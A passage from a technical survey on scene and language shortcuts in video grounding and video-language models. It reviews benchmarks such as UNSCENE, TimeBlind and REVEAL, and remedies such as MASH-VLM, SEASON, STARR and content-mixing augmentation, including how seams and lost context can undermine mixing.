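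These clips made up about 6% of the training data, but they raised a two-billion-parameter model's average over twelve benchmark scores from 61.5 to 66.0. Partway through training, accuracy on speed questions from existing benchmarks was 65.3% with them and 32.4% without. Replacing them with questions about whether a clip runs forwards or backwards gave an average of only 61.2, so the variety of edits seems to matter.

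The gain also depends on the frozen encoder. With SigLIP, an image encoder trained on captions much as CLIP was, the same clips raised accuracy on speed questions from 34.0% to only 45.4%. Grounding models that rely on CLIP features might therefore gain less from this kind of training.

Reversal would be easy to apply to grounding. If a door opens from 5 to 8 seconds in a 30-second video, the reversed video shows it closing from 22 to 25 seconds, and only the verb in the query has to change. A model that looks only for the door would find the right moment in both versions, so the test video should contain both an opening and a closing. The method doesn't suit every action, since a workout looks much the same in either direction.

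## Large video-language models: tests and training remedies

A grounding model that takes a shortcut returns the wrong interval, or the right one for the wrong reason. A video-language model answers in text, so the same shortcut can make it describe something that didn't happen. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *MASH-VLM* that existing models, when shown a video of people boxing in a library, answered that the scene was a boxing ring. The models also described a person skiing or snowboarding in a video of a snow-covered mountain with nobody on it.

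The language model can also cause errors by itself. It has learned from text that cooks cut food before they serve it, so it can give a plausible answer about a cooking video without using the video. Reporting the skier on the empty mountain is probably a different kind of error, because the model has to recognise the snow before skiing becomes a likely answer. A test for reliance on scenery has to use videos in which the scenery and the action conflict, while a test for reliance on language can remove the video or make it contradict the words.

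### Boxing in a library

Bae and colleagues built a benchmark called UNSCENE from 1,320 YouTube videos. In 719 of them, a person does something in an unusual place, such as kicking a ball on a basketball court. The other 601 show places without people. The wrong answers are GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions for what usually goes with a scene or action, based only on its written label. For the basketball court video, they include "dunking" as the action and "soccer field" as the scene.

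Each item has two yes-or-no questions, one about the true label and one about a wrong label, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of items right, and always answering "yes" would get none right.

| Model | Action, empty scene | Action, unusual place | Scene, unusual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.3 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Chat-UniVi | 6.7 | 22.5 | 23.4 |
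| VideoChat | 33.6 | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| VideoChat2 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| ST-LLM | 24.8 | 44.4 | 36.3 |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9 | 38.4 | 80.3 |

MASH-VLM, which Bae and colleagues propose, has the best average by almost 17 points. Its lead comes from recognising places and from reporting fewer nonexistent actions in empty ones. The middle column comes closest to testing whether a model can find a workout without relying on the gym, and MASH-VLM does worse there than VideoChat2 and ST-LLM.

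Several models score below 25%, which suggests that they often give the same answer to both questions. A model that nearly always answers "yes" would fail on the empty mountain even if the snow didn't influence it. To distinguish this bias from the effect of the scenery, a tester could also ask about an action that doesn't suit the scene, such as cooking on the mountain. If the model answers "yes" about skiing and "no" about cooking, the scenery is causing the error.

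The five models that Bae and colleagues compare with their own date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores say little about current systems.

### A person in front of another video's background

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou and colleagues tested a newer video-language model, InternVL3, on videos that show a person from one clip against the background of another. Each question offers five actions: the one the person is doing, the one that matches the background, and three chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of videos for which each model chose each kind of answer. Slow-Only is a video classifier, and CLIP and SigLIP 2 are image models that received only the middle frame.

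| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 29.3 | 53.7 | 17.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 25.5 | 58.9 | 15.6 |
| Slow-Only | 35.8 | 55.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3 | 48.8 | 10.9 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7 | 48.4 | 5.9 |

All five models pick the background's action more often than the person's. The larger InternVL3 picks the person's action 5.4 percentage points more often than the smaller one, but it picks the background's action only 0.4 points less often. Nearly all of its gain comes from picking the random options less often. Showing InternVL3 more frames works better than using the larger model, because it raises the share of correct answers and lowers the share that match the background.

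The effect depends heavily on the background. When CLIP classified videos using all 400 Kinetics labels, it labeled 89% of those with a weather studio behind the person as "presenting weather forecast". The background never led it to choose "playing clarinet", probably because people play the clarinet in many kinds of places.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce GPT-4o mini's bias by changing its prompt. With a neutral question, the model chose the background's action 51.4% of the time. Telling it to focus on the person and ignore the background lowered this to 47.0%, a drop of 4.4 points. The paper's main text gives the drop as 4.75 points, but that figure is for a different prompt, which put "a video of a human" before each option and also made the model choose the person's action less often.

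GPT-4.1 then wrote twenty more prompts, using feedback from a quarter of the videos. On the remaining videos, the best of these lowered the background's share to 41.6% and raised the person's from 39.1% to 46.7%. All twenty prompts give much the same instruction, yet the background's share ranged from 41.6% to 50.3%, so picking the best result probably overstates what a good prompt can do. GPT-4o mini also followed the opposite instruction only loosely, choosing the person's action 35.8% of the time when told to look only at the background.

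### Searching for the misleading object

Tests like these require somebody to guess in advance which scenery will mislead a model. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, in *TROVE*, present a method that searches for it, given a trained model and a set of labelled videos. TROVE turns each frame into a motionless video by repeating it, encodes the result with the model, and groups similar frames into clusters. One cluster might contain frames with trees. For a cluster $C$ and an action label $y$, TROVE adds two scores:

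$$\text{ECS} = \text{acc}_{\text{without } C} - \text{acc}_{\text{with } C}, \qquad \text{SBS} = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in C_{\text{wrong}}} p(\hat{y} \mid x, x, \ldots, x)$$

The error contribution score (ECS) measures how much worse the model does on videos of action $y$ when they contain a frame from the cluster. The static bias score (SBS) uses frames from videos the model misclassified. It measures the model's confidence in the same wrong label $\hat{y}$ when the input is only one of these frames, repeated.

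VideoCLIP-XL mistakes "swinging on something" for "climbing tree" when trees are in view. The first score alone can't show that the trees cause this error, because videos with trees might be harder for some other reason, such as a distant camera. If a single frozen frame produces the same wrong answer, the error doesn't depend on movement.

To test TROVE, Varma and colleagues trained 101 small models on synthetic sequences of a moving circle. They added a static feature, such as a red background, mostly to sequences where the circle moved south, so they knew which shortcut each model was likely to learn. Between 97.8% and 100% of the first 25 images TROVE returned contained the planted feature, depending on the feature's type. Ranking images by the model's confidence alone did almost as well for added objects (97.0%) but much worse for backgrounds (60.6%).

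On Kinetics-400, TROVE found between 36 and 116 static biases in each of six video models, averaging 84.5. Four image models averaged 134.5. These counts are only roughly comparable because TROVE forms its clusters from each model's own features. Varma and colleagues confirmed one of the biases with a separate object detector. VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy on "sticking tongue out" was 15.4 points lower when a baby was in view, and its wrong answers included "carrying baby".

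Varma and colleagues also used the results to repair models without retraining them. They learned special text prompts for each problematic cluster and applied them whenever a test video contained a frame from that cluster. VideoCLIP-XL's top-five accuracy rose from 51.7% to 94.4% on the labels that the biases affected most, and from 82.2% to 86.7% across all videos with the 20 worst static features. The video encoder stays the same, so the model doesn't get better at recognising swinging. The new prompts may simply make "swinging on something" a likelier answer whenever trees appear.

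All of these models compare a video with a list of labels, as CLIP does, instead of generating text. TROVE should also work on a video-language model that chooses from fixed answers, if its internal features and answer probabilities are available.

### Two videos that differ only in time

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the scenery useless as a clue by pairing videos that show the same people, objects and place. In one of its 600 pairs, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the videos. A model gets credit for a pair only if all four answers are correct. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, and a model that uses only static cues would score zero because it would give the same answers for both videos.

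| Model | All four answers correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5 |
| Molmo2, 8 billion parameters | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.6 |

The controls are unusually thorough. GPT-5 scored 4.5% with one random frame, 3.0% with the frames in random order and 1.5% without any video. The question text therefore reveals almost nothing about the answer, and adding a single frame helps little.

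A low score on TimeBlind shows that a model failed to use movement or order, but it doesn't show that the model relied on scenery. The model may have missed the relevant moment, since the models received one frame per second of videos that last 8.5 seconds on average. With five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56.2% and GPT-5 to 51.0%, but both scores fell at ten frames per second. Sparse sampling explains part of the gap between models and people, but most of the gap remains.

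Accuracy also depends on the type of question. GPT-5 correctly answered 58.3% of questions about events, such as whether something is opening or closing, but only 32.4% of questions about how an event unfolds, such as its speed or force.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two best-scoring models in the comparison, came out in 2025, and later models may do much better. GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, did well on the multiple-choice version of *FADE*, but that test is too different from TimeBlind to show how the model would do there.

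### Answers that come from the words

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reports five tests of twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and several versions of Qwen. Three examine whether wording, a user's claims or an expected course of events can override the video. The other two test whether models recognise camera movements and combine information from several frames. None of the five puts the background in conflict with the action.

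For the wording test, Sethuraman and colleagues asked about the order of steps in cooking videos. They rearranged the steps in the videos, replaced all the frames with black ones, or substituted an unrelated video. In the last two cases, the right answer is that the video doesn't show the action. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Steps rearranged | Black frames | Unrelated video |
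|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL does badly on all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually reports the rearranged order correctly, so it does use the video. Its main problem is that it keeps answering when there is nothing to see. Across the models, 56% to 70% of errors were answers that gave the usual order of cooking steps, compared with 2.6% of people's errors.

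Another test presents a false statement about the video as an expert's observation and asks whether it is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9% of these statements and people rejected 89.6%, but the other ten models each rejected fewer than half. Sethuraman and colleagues point out that they didn't include true statements for comparison. The results therefore can't distinguish deference to the user from a general tendency to agree, a problem UNSCENE shares.

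Sethuraman and colleagues also looked for information about time inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A simple classifier trained on the vision encoder's output could tell whether a video ran forwards or backwards 73.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model but only 51.4% at layer 18. They conclude that expectations about how events normally unfold override the signal in the later layers. However, within the language model they tested only the last visual token, and the information could have moved to the text tokens by the later layers.

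The classifier identified the direction of camera movement only 39.3% of the time even from the vision encoder's features, compared with 25% for guessing. If the encoder barely represents a movement, changing the language model can't do much to recover it.

### Keeping places and changes apart

MASH-VLM tries to stop the language model from mixing up scenes and actions. It builds two sets of visual tokens from CLIP's features. The spatial tokens keep the layout of the picture but average over time. The temporal tokens contain summaries of each frame and the differences between neighbouring frames. Ordinary attention would let these two sets exchange information, so MASH-VLM adds a mask to the attention scores:

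$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if tokens } i \text{ and } j \text{ are of the same type} \\ -\infty & \text{if one is spatial and the other temporal} \end{cases}$$

The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero. The question and answer words can still attend to both sets.

Bae and colleagues also change how the model encodes token positions. They argue that words attend more to visual tokens that are closer to them in the sequence, so they give the spatial and temporal tokens shared position numbers in half of the dimensions that encode position.

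The new position numbers raised scores more than the mask did. The mask raised the average UNSCENE score from 42.1 to 45.4, and adding the position numbers raised it to 57.9. On MVBench, a general test of video understanding, the mask made almost no difference (55.4 to 55.5), while the position numbers added two points.

The separation is also incomplete, because about two thirds of the temporal tokens summarize whole frames. A summary of a frame from the boxing video still represents the library, so a model that identifies actions from temporal tokens alone can still be misled by the background. This may be why MASH-VLM doesn't get the top score on actions in unusual places.

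### Subtracting a version without change

Some corrections require no training at all. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *SEASON*, compare the model's answer for the real video with its answer for a version in which the differences between frames have been weakened. At each layer $l$ of the vision encoder, they mix the features $h'_{l,t}$ of frame $t$ with the average $d_l$ over all frames:

$$h_{l,t} = (1-\beta)\,h'_{l,t} + \beta\, d_l$$

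This resembles the augmentation that blends a still frame into a whole video, but here the altered video serves as a bad example while the model is writing its answer. Let $z$ be the score of a possible next word given the real video and $\tilde{z}$ its score given the altered one. The model then chooses words by

$$(1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,\tilde{z}$$

Suppose a man closes a door, but the model scores "opens" at 2.0 and "closes" at 1.8. Without the changes over time, the gap widens, with "opens" at 2.2 and "closes" at 1.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, "opens" gets 3.0 − 1.1 = 1.9 and "closes" gets 2.7 − 0.7 = 2.0, so the correct word now scores higher.

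The full method also subtracts scores computed from a noisy version of the video, to catch invented objects. For each word, it divides the penalty between the two altered versions according to how much each shifts the model's attention from frame to frame. Wu and colleagues report that SEASON outperforms earlier training-free methods on three tests of invented content and improves results on four general video tests. Answers require more computation because the method scores three versions of the video at every word.

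The subtraction works only when the real video contains changes that the encoder represents. Almost nothing moves in the video of the empty mountain, so $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ are nearly equal, the formula returns roughly $z$, and the hallucinated skier remains. The subtraction also can't help when the encoder represents two movements in nearly the same way, as seems to happen with camera directions in Qwen2.5-VL.

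### An action clip among unrelated clips

*Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) applies a form of content mixing, similar to the methods used for grounding models, to a model that writes captions. Zhu and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on detailed captions made it write longer descriptions that included actions nobody performed. The model often described the surroundings correctly but got the action wrong. In one case, it described somebody opening a drawer and taking out a bowl, actions that fit the kitchen setting but didn't occur in the video.

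Their method, STARR, starts with clips of actions and detailed captions that people wrote for them. It picks several other clips at random that show moving backgrounds but no significant action, joins them, and inserts the action clip at a random place. The caption of the action clip stays the training target for the whole video. The model learns with the ordinary loss for predicting the next word:

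$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid V_{\text{mixed}},\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the caption's tokens. If the gym workout appears between shots of a forest and a street, a model that describes the forest will predict the caption badly, so the model has to find and describe the workout.

The added clips contain no significant action, so they are unlikely to match the caption, and STARR largely avoids the false negatives that affect mixing for grounding. But this also makes the right clip easy to find, because it is the only one with significant action. That clip also keeps its original background, so the red gym still predicts a caption about a workout.

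### A reward for looking at certain tokens

STARR's second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four captions for each video, a set of rewards scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Besides rewards for accuracy, format and length, Zhu and colleagues add one for attention.

To decide which parts of the video deserve attention, they freeze a copy of the model as it was just before the current training step. This copy receives the video with the correct caption, and they add up how much attention the words pay to each visual token. The top 25% count as relevant to the action. For each relevant token $i$, they then calculate $a_i$, the average attention it receives from the words of the new caption, and combine two rewards:

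$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{mean}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{var}}, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(a_i)}{\tau_v}\right)$$

$R_{\text{mean}}$ rises with the average of the $a_i$, and $R_{\text{var}}$ is higher when the attention is spread evenly. The threshold $\tau_v$ sets how uneven the attention must be for $R_{\text{var}}$ to fall to zero.

The reward therefore goes to the tokens the model already attends to most when given the correct caption. If the word "exercises" makes it attend to the red wall, the reward strengthens that association, and the evenness term encourages it to attend to the wall as much as to the woman's arms.

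Zhu and colleagues checked the selection against marked evidence of the actions. The selected tokens overlapped with this evidence by 44.1% in time and position together, compared with 20.5% for the same number of random tokens. In time alone, the overlap was 64.5%, compared with 39.7% for random tokens. The selection is clearly better than chance, but it includes a lot besides the action.

They acknowledge that some of the selected tokens show static background objects. To counteract this, they add another reward, which a separate language model gives to captions that leave out irrelevant descriptions of the surroundings. But a model can leave a gym out of its caption and still use it to guess the action.

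### What each part of STARR adds

On MotionBench, a multiple-choice test about movement, accuracy was 3.01 points higher than the base model's. The appendix breaks this result down and adds a more direct measure, for which five people checked captions for 400 videos, two people per video, without knowing which model had written them. They recorded how many captions contained an action that the video didn't show and what share of the real actions the captions mentioned. All figures in the table are percentages.

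| Training | MotionBench | Captions with an invented action | Real actions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.83 | 29.78 | 66.41 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.27 | 28.76 | 70.23 |
| Fine-tuning with inserted clips | 55.83 | 25.24 | 71.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 55.69 | 26.60 | 71.53 |
| Inserted clips, then reinforcement learning | 56.21 | 23.53 | 72.74 |
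| The same, with the attention reward | 56.68 | 21.30 | 74.28 |
| The same, with the surroundings reward instead | 56.60 | 22.32 | 73.60 |
| Everything | 57.84 | 19.71 | 75.55 |

Inserting clips adds only about half a point on MotionBench, whether or not reinforcement learning follows. It has a clearer effect on captions, lowering the share that contain an invented action by 3.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.3). The captions also mention more of the real actions, so the drop doesn't come from the model describing less.

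The attention reward lowers the share of invented actions by a further 2.2 points (interval 0.8 to 3.7), so it helps on average even though the choice of tokens is imperfect. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs, which could be large enough to matter for effects of this size.

The full model led the base model by about three points on MotionBench at one, two and four frames per second, so frame sampling doesn't explain the improvement. On Video-MME, a general video test, the full model scored 57.77, compared with 56.45 for ordinary fine-tuning.

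The paper's most striking result is much weaker evidence for the method. On a test that Zhu and colleagues built, with questions about how and why people perform actions, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 91.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data reached 85.9%, so about seven eighths of the gain came from familiarity with the task. Without any video, the final model still scored 37.1%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

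Part of the training uses questions meant to require the video. Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write multiple-choice questions about the order, duration and causes of actions, then used DeepSeek-R1, a text-only language model, to remove those that could be answered from the words alone. They kept 6,134. This filter discourages reliance on language, but it can't detect reliance on scenery, because a model that sees one frame may still be able to answer a question that a text-only model can't. A second filter could remove questions that an image model can answer. The ablations don't show how much the selected questions contribute.

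Not all invented actions come from scenery, so a drop in their number is only indirect evidence that the shortcut has weakened. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of videos that show different actions in the same scene. The model got 54 of 100 pairs right after ordinary fine-tuning and 71 after fine-tuning with inserted clips. Because the model can't use the shared scene to tell the two videos apart, this is the best evidence that inserting clips helps it recognise actions. Zhu and colleagues don't report this test for the attention reward or the complete method.

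It isn't obvious why changing the surrounding clips should help, since the action clip keeps its original scene during training. Searching for the only clip with an action may teach the model to pay more attention to movement. The longer, more varied videos might also help for reasons unrelated to scenery. Filling the added clips with other people's actions would test the first explanation, because the model could no longer find the right clip by looking for any movement. Only the caption would indicate which action to describe, so the prompt would need to identify the intended clip without naming its action.

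## Seams, lost context and static cues inside the target: where mixing fails

In a STARR video, the action clip is easy to find because nobody does anything in the other clips. Mixing can also give away the target in grounding. If the target is the only footage from its own video, a model can find it by looking for the stretch that doesn't match the rest, without reading the query. Mixing can remove footage that the query refers to, and it leaves the scenery inside the target unchanged.

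### Finding the target by its source

A *seam* is the break where footage from two videos meets. Stored features have no visible join, but a change of source still affects the vectors. Suppose two clips from the same video have an average cosine similarity of 0.8, and two clips from different videos 0.5. A mixed video keeps the 15 workout clips and takes the other 60 from a cooking video. The average similarity of a workout clip to the other 74 clips is

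$$\frac{14 \times 0.8 + 60 \times 0.5}{74} \approx 0.56$$

and for a cooking clip it is about 0.74. Self-attention compares every clip with every other, so a model could learn to pick the clips that least resemble the rest. This rule works on every training video built in this way, but not on real videos, where the target and its surroundings have the same source.

The rule works less well when some of the original surroundings stay. CVA replaces only about 17 of the gym video's 75 clips, so the workout belongs to the majority. In TD-DETR, a fraction $\alpha$ of the surrounding clips stays on average. A model that returned all the footage from the original gym video would get an IoU of about

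$$\frac{15}{15 + 60\alpha}$$

This is 1 when $\alpha$ is 0, about 0.71 at 0.1, 0.45 at 0.3 and 0.26 at 0.7.

### The collapse at α = 0

Zhou and colleagues report these results for TD-DETR on the QVHighlights validation split.

| α | R1@0.5 | R1@0.7 | Average mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 11.61 | 3.35 | 10.09 |
| 0.3 | 65.10 | 51.94 | 47.55 |
| 0.5 | 64.77 | 51.10 | 47.95 |
| 0.7 | 65.88 | 53.67 | 49.05 |
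| 0.9 | 64.19 | 51.23 | 47.94 |

Their explanation is that a higher $\alpha$ helps by keeping more of the target's own video, until the surroundings vary too little at 0.9. That hardly accounts for a gap of more than 50 points between the first two rows, but seams could. At $\alpha = 0$ the source identifies the target perfectly, and TD-DETR appears to train only on mixed videos, so nothing in training would penalise a model for using the source as a cue. This is an inference, since nobody has checked which cues the failed model uses.

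The target's position could also explain the collapse. TD-DETR joins what is left of the original video to a block of clips from its partner. At $\alpha = 0$ only the target is left, so it always lies at the same end of the new video. A model could learn to always predict that end, which would usually be wrong on real videos.

It is also possible that the table for $\alpha$ was swapped with the one for $\beta$, the weight of the clips relative to the difference tokens. Zhou and colleagues write that they varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, and $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 with an extra run at 0. But each table contains the values they describe for the other parameter. They also mention poor predictions at $\beta = 0$, a setting missing from the $\beta$ table. If the tables were swapped, the top row shows the run at $\beta = 0$, and the collapse happened because the model received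 only difference tokens, not because of seams.

The results at $\alpha = 0.1$ support this explanation. A model that picked out the original footage would still do well on the training videos at this setting, and the gym workout would still be close to one end, so both seams and position should hurt performance somewhat. Yet average mAP in the preprint was only half a point below its best value. If the later tables were indeed swapped, the later figure for 0.1 is 48.87, also very close to the best. When a shortcut sometimes fails, training may still push the model to learn something better, so a sudden collapse between 0.1 and 0 can't be ruled out. But the table is poor evidence for the seam argument until somebody repeats the run at $\alpha = 0$ with the target in random positions.

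### Evidence that models learn the edits

AMR comes closer to that experiment, because it replaces all the surroundings but inserts the target at a random place. With one-stage training, R1@0.7 fell by 2.6 points, which Wei and colleagues attribute to abrupt cuts. That is far from a collapse, but the training mix may have included real videos that limited the damage.

Adding distractors recovered nearly all of that loss. The distractors come from the same video as the target, so a change of source no longer identifies the target. The recovery fits the seam explanation, but distractors also make the model compare similar events, which could help even if seams were not the problem.

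Research on still images has isolated the effect better. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained a detector to find particular household products, such as one brand of cereal, using images made by cutting out the products and pasting them into photographs of rooms. They then tested the detector on real photographs of kitchens. These rows differ only in how the pasted products were blended.

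| Blending | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| The same, with each scene repeated under different blending | 73.7 |

Dwibedi and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on plain pasted images learns the artefacts at the edges and often ignores the product. Poisson blending, which smooths the edges and adjusts the lighting, does worse than no blending, so smoothing the edges is not enough. Varying the edges works better, presumably because no single kind of edge then marks the product. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) also reports the best results for a mixture of methods, and the worst for plain pasting.

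Networks can use traces that people would miss. *Sparse in Space and Time* (2022), a paper on matching sound to pictures, describes how some video compression leaves evenly spaced artefacts. A network trained to predict when a short excerpt starts can exploit these artefacts, and its top guesses are then evenly spaced too.

Some researchers deliberately train models to find edits. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for hard cuts, cross-fades and camera jumps using frozen features from V-JEPA 2, a video encoder. *OmniReasoner* (2026) trains a model partly on long videos in which a short clip from elsewhere replaces the picture, the sound or both, and the model has to find the replaced stretch. Splicing a target into another video accidentally creates nearly the same task, because only the query distinguishes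 finding the target from finding the edit.

### Hiding or avoiding the seam

In grounding, the equivalent of varied blending would be to put seams in many places, so that they no longer mark the target. CVA comes close, because its randomly chosen replacement clips create seams away from the target. BackgroundMix doesn't, because it replaces each surrounding piece whole, so every seam falls on an edge of the target. The best-supported fix is Wei and colleagues' two-stage training, which uses spliced videos first and then real ones. It beat two rounds of training on real videos alone.

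In *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) move the target by cutting footage from the start of a video or adding blank clips there. They worry that the model will learn separate habits for original and edited videos, since the two are easy to tell apart. They therefore train a small network, called a discriminator, to distinguish them, and a gradient reversal layer multiplies its gradient by −1 before passing it back to the grounding model. This pushes the grounding model towards features that are similar for both kinds of video, much as Choi and colleagues tried to keep a classifier from identifying the scene.

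Another loss rewards the model for giving different answers for the original and edited videos, because the target has moved in the edited one. The table gives scores on the Charades-CD test moments whose positions are distributed differently from those in training.

| Training | R1@0.5 | R1@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original videos only | 47.50 | 25.96 |
| With edited videos | 49.69 | 28.21 |
| With edited videos and the discriminator | 48.63 | 25.99 |
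| With edited videos and the loss for different answers | 48.96 | 26.41 |
| With edited videos and both | 51.26 | 29.68 |

Adding the discriminator alone removes almost all of the R1@0.7 gain from the edited videos. It helps only when combined with the other loss, and the two together score 1.5 points higher than the edited videos alone. Ren and colleagues suggest that with either addition alone, the model fails to capture how the timing differs between the two versions. That is plausible for the discriminator, since features that don't show whether a video has been edited may also not show where the target was moved.

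This discriminator also receives one vector for the whole video, so even if it could no longer detect that a video contained a seam, the seam's location might still be recoverable from the clip vectors. *Learning to Localize Actions from Moments* (2020) applies the idea at a finer scale. It generates features for the missing footage before and after isolated action clips, and uses a discriminator to make each stretch of these features resemble real context. A discriminator for content mixing would need to work at a similar scale.

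### When the surroundings are part of the evidence

Ren and colleagues give the example query "Child is running again." Suppose the child runs from 10 to 20 seconds, rests, and runs again from 60 to 70 seconds. The target is the later run, but a method that replaces all the surroundings removes the earlier one. The query is then false because the child runs only once. If training still rewards the model for choosing that run, the model learns to ignore "again".

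Full invariance to context would make this query impossible to answer. Let $T$ be the target, $C$ its surroundings and $q$ the query. Invariance means that the model $f$ gives the target the same score whatever surrounds it:

$$f(T, C, q) = f(T, C', q) \quad \text{for all } C, C'$$

If the two runs look alike and each score depends only on the run and the query, both runs get the same score, so the model can only guess between them and will be right half the time. A better requirement is that the score should stay the same only when changing the surroundings doesn't change the correct answer. Replacing the child's rest with a street scene meets this requirement, but replacing the earlier run does not.

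Mixing does more damage to such queries when it replaces more footage. The earlier run fills five clips. If CVA replaces a random 30% of the unprotected clips, the chance that all five disappear is about $0.3^5$, or 0.2%, so at least part of the earlier run nearly always remains. AMR and BackgroundMix would always remove the whole run.

Park and colleagues leave queries with explicit temporal relations out of their augmentation and plan a more careful method for them in future work. This prevents false labels, but the model then sees these queries only in their original videos, with all the original shortcuts. Ren and colleagues still augment such queries. When a query contains a word such as "again", "first", "after" or "continue", they add blank clips but never cut any footage. This changes the target's position while keeping any earlier event the query refers to in the video.

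Both rules can miss queries that depend on earlier footage but contain no obvious word that signals this. For example, "The boy gets back on his bike" is true only if he was on it before. A language model could flag such queries more reliably than a word list. It could also identify the earlier event, so that mixing could keep the footage of that event and replace the rest.

### What protected neighbours do

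CVA gains one point in R1@0.7 from protecting a neighbour on each side, which suggests that context may also help with ordinary queries. In the table, HIT@1 is the percentage of queries for which the model's highest-rated clip is a real highlight.

| Protected clips on each side | R1@0.5 | mAP at 0.5 | HIT@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.45 | 65.37 | 68.02 |
| 1 | 65.32 | 65.92 | 68.44 |
| 2 | 64.88 | 65.41 | 67.21 |
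| 3 | 64.71 | 65.22 | 66.98 |

Moon and colleagues get the best result with one neighbour on every metric they report. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the differences are small and all the metrics in a table row presumably come from the same trained model.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from context. Without protection, a seam can fall on the edge of the target, where a model can use it to place the boundary. Protecting one neighbour on each side keeps every seam at least one clip away from the target. To separate the two explanations, a tester could replace the neighbours with other clips from the same video, which would remove the immediate context without putting footage from another source at the edge.

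A protected neighbour also covers only two seconds. That may be enough to show a woman reaching for a weight, but it can't preserve a run that ended 40 seconds earlier. So we can't tell from the figures whether CVA handles "again" correctly.

We can't tell from the replacement ratio either. Increasing it from 30% to 40% raised R1@0.7 and lowered R1@0.5 by only about five or six queries each. If only a few queries depend on distant events, a model could get most of them wrong with little effect on these averages, so those queries need to be scored separately.

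Action recognition has a similar problem. *DEVIAS* (2023) criticises methods that train models to disregard the scene, because the scene can contain useful information. Its model learns one representation for the action and another for the scene. A grounding model could likewise represent the event and its surroundings separately, and use the surroundings when the query requires them.

### A scorer that sees only scenery

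Mixing along the timeline never changes the target's frames, so a target filmed in a gym still shows the gym. Consider a scorer that cannot recognize exercise and rates each clip only by how well the place fits "a gym with red lighting". It would give the red gym 0.9, a gym with white lighting 0.8, and a beach or street 0.1, then select the stretch with the highest score.

The last column of the table uses the saliency loss from the standard grounding model, which penalises a clip outside the target unless it scores at least 0.2 below a clip inside it. The figures are averages over the 60 clips outside the target.

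| Surroundings of the workout | Scorer's answer | IoU | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 50–100 s | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Beach | 60–90 s | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gym with white lighting | 60–90 s | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| The same red gym, with nobody exercising | 0–150 s | 0.2 | 0.20 |

In the original video, the scorer includes the 20 seconds when the woman stands around and gets a small penalty. With a beach on both sides, it finds the workout exactly and gets no penalty. Mixing has made the shortcut more accurate, so the loss does not push the scorer to learn about exercise.

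The gym with white lighting makes the task harder, but the scorer still finds the workout. It can remove the penalty by giving more weight to the colour of the light, which is another static cue. It has to recognise the exercise only in the bottom row, where the place is the same inside and outside the target.

CVA's partial replacement has a milder version of the same problem. On average, about 7.6 of the 10 gym clips outside the target remain. If no replacement scores above 0.7, the average penalty drops from 0.033 to 0.025, so the mixed video discourages the scenery shortcut slightly less than the original does.

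TD-DETR's comparison of partner videos fits this account on QVHighlights, but less well on Charades-STA, where dissimilar partners did slightly better than random ones.

The examples researchers choose to show their models' progress often depend on static cues too. For the query "A teacher is writing on a white board", Zhou and colleagues show three older models choosing a stretch of video where the teacher writes on a screen, while TD-DETR finds the whiteboard stretch almost exactly. In another example, the query mentions make-up, but the older models choose a stretch showing a woman with food and clothes. Zhou and colleagues describe these errors as confusing a screen with a whiteboard and clothes with make-up, but a single frame is enough to tell either pair apart.

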